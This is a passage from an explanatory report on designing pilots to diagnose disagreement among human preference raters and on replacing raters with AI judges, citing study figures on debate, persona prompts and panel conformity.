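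Kraus and Kroll suggest deciding which disagreements to keep by the type of task. If people disagree about how often the name Susan appears in a document, someone has miscounted, but disagreement about whether a text is sexist probably involves their experiences and beliefs and is worth keeping. Preference labels are hard to classify this way because two responses can differ in arithmetic, tone and politics at once. Developers therefore need evidence from their own raters and items to decide which disagreements to keep.

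### A pilot to tell the causes apart

A developer could get much of that evidence from a pilot with 100 raters, after using about 50 trial items to fix the instructions. Each rater labels 45 ordinary pairs, relabels five of them, and answers ten golden questions. With ten raters per ordinary pair, the pilot covers 450 pairs and produces 6,000 labels. At AlpacaFarm's rate of $0.25 per label, that costs $1,500 before bonuses.

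The design yields 500 repeated items. If raters give the same answer 80% of the time, the margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{500}} \approx 0.035$$

or about 3.5 points either way. This assumes that the repeats are independent, which isn't quite true when some raters are more careful than others. If a tenth of the variation lies between raters, the margin grows to about four points with 100 raters who repeat five items each, and to about six with 25 raters who repeat 20 each. Recruiting more people and repeating fewer items with each is therefore better. The developer should swap the order of the two responses on the second showing and wait at least a few days, so that raters can't rely on memory or position.

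The golden questions should include some on which the longer or more confident response is wrong, and some that popular chatbots get wrong. A questionnaire on a different day should ask about moral views and the specific issues in the prompts, since these predict labels better than demographics do. Finally, the developer offers a randomly chosen half of the raters extra pay for each golden question they answer correctly. The combination of results is more informative than any one of them:

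| Result of the pilot | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Raters contradict themselves and miss golden questions, and the bonus improves both | Inattention | Shorter tasks, more time, linear pay for quality, more labels |
| Raters contradict themselves but pass golden questions, and the bonus changes little | No settled view, or responses of nearly equal quality | A "no preference" option or a better question |
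| Raters repeat their answers but disagree with others, and the questionnaire predicts who sides with whom | Values | A written standard, a panel or approval from both sides |
| Raters repeat their answers but disagree with others, and the questionnaire predicts nothing | Different readings of the task, or personal taste | Ask for reasons, then revise the instructions |
| Raters agree with themselves and others but choose the longer response when it is wrong | A shared shortcut | Redesign the task, since more labels won't help |

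The bonus comparison is the weakest part of a pilot this size. With 250 repeats in each half, the developer would have a good chance of detecting an effect only if the bonus raised the repeat rate by about ten points or more. Detecting a five-point improvement would take about four times as many repeats. If no effect is visible, the bonus may also have been too small to change raters' behavior.

Most projects will probably find both inattention and differences in values. Raters might skim long answers about tax law and disagree sincerely about abortion, so the developer should analyse each type of prompt separately and choose a remedy for each. Averaging over the whole dataset could lead the developer to a remedy that suits neither.

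### Replacing raters with AI judges

Developers can also have AI models choose the better response. AI judges make their own mistakes, but they could remove much of the error that comes from human fatigue and haste. The study of detailed definitions also found that they followed written rules more faithfully than people did.

Reading more arguments does not always make a model's judgements more accurate. In tests by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance. Newer models may do better.

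Using AI judges does not remove the problem of values, because the developer's training and instructions determine which values the judges apply. Prompts can also change their factual beliefs. Carro and colleagues instructed some judges to hold a true general belief about the subject and others to hold a false one. Claude Sonnet 4 was right 91% of the time with the true belief and 13% with the false one. After a debate, its accuracy was 93% and 8%, respectively. Rahman and colleagues found that instructions can also improve accuracy. After debate, AI judges with human-like personas were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for people and 69.8% for AI judges without personas.

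Using several copies of one model as judges does little to improve accuracy. Carro and colleagues found no significant gain from enlarging a panel of Claude Sonnet 4 judges from three to seven, probably because copies tend to make the same mistakes. When seven copies discussed a question, outnumbered judges with the right answer abandoned it 16.5% of the time, while those with the wrong answer corrected it only 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed different models and personas, outnumbered judges abandoned right answers 11.1% of the time and corrected wrong ones 27.8% of the time.

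Repeated items are also much less useful for testing an AI judge, because a model at fixed settings will usually give the same verdict again, whether or not it is a good one. People therefore have to check some of the model's decisions, and they face the same incentive problem as raters who use an AI assistant. Planted errors can keep these checkers attentive, but only if the developer can already recognise the kind of mistake they need to catch.
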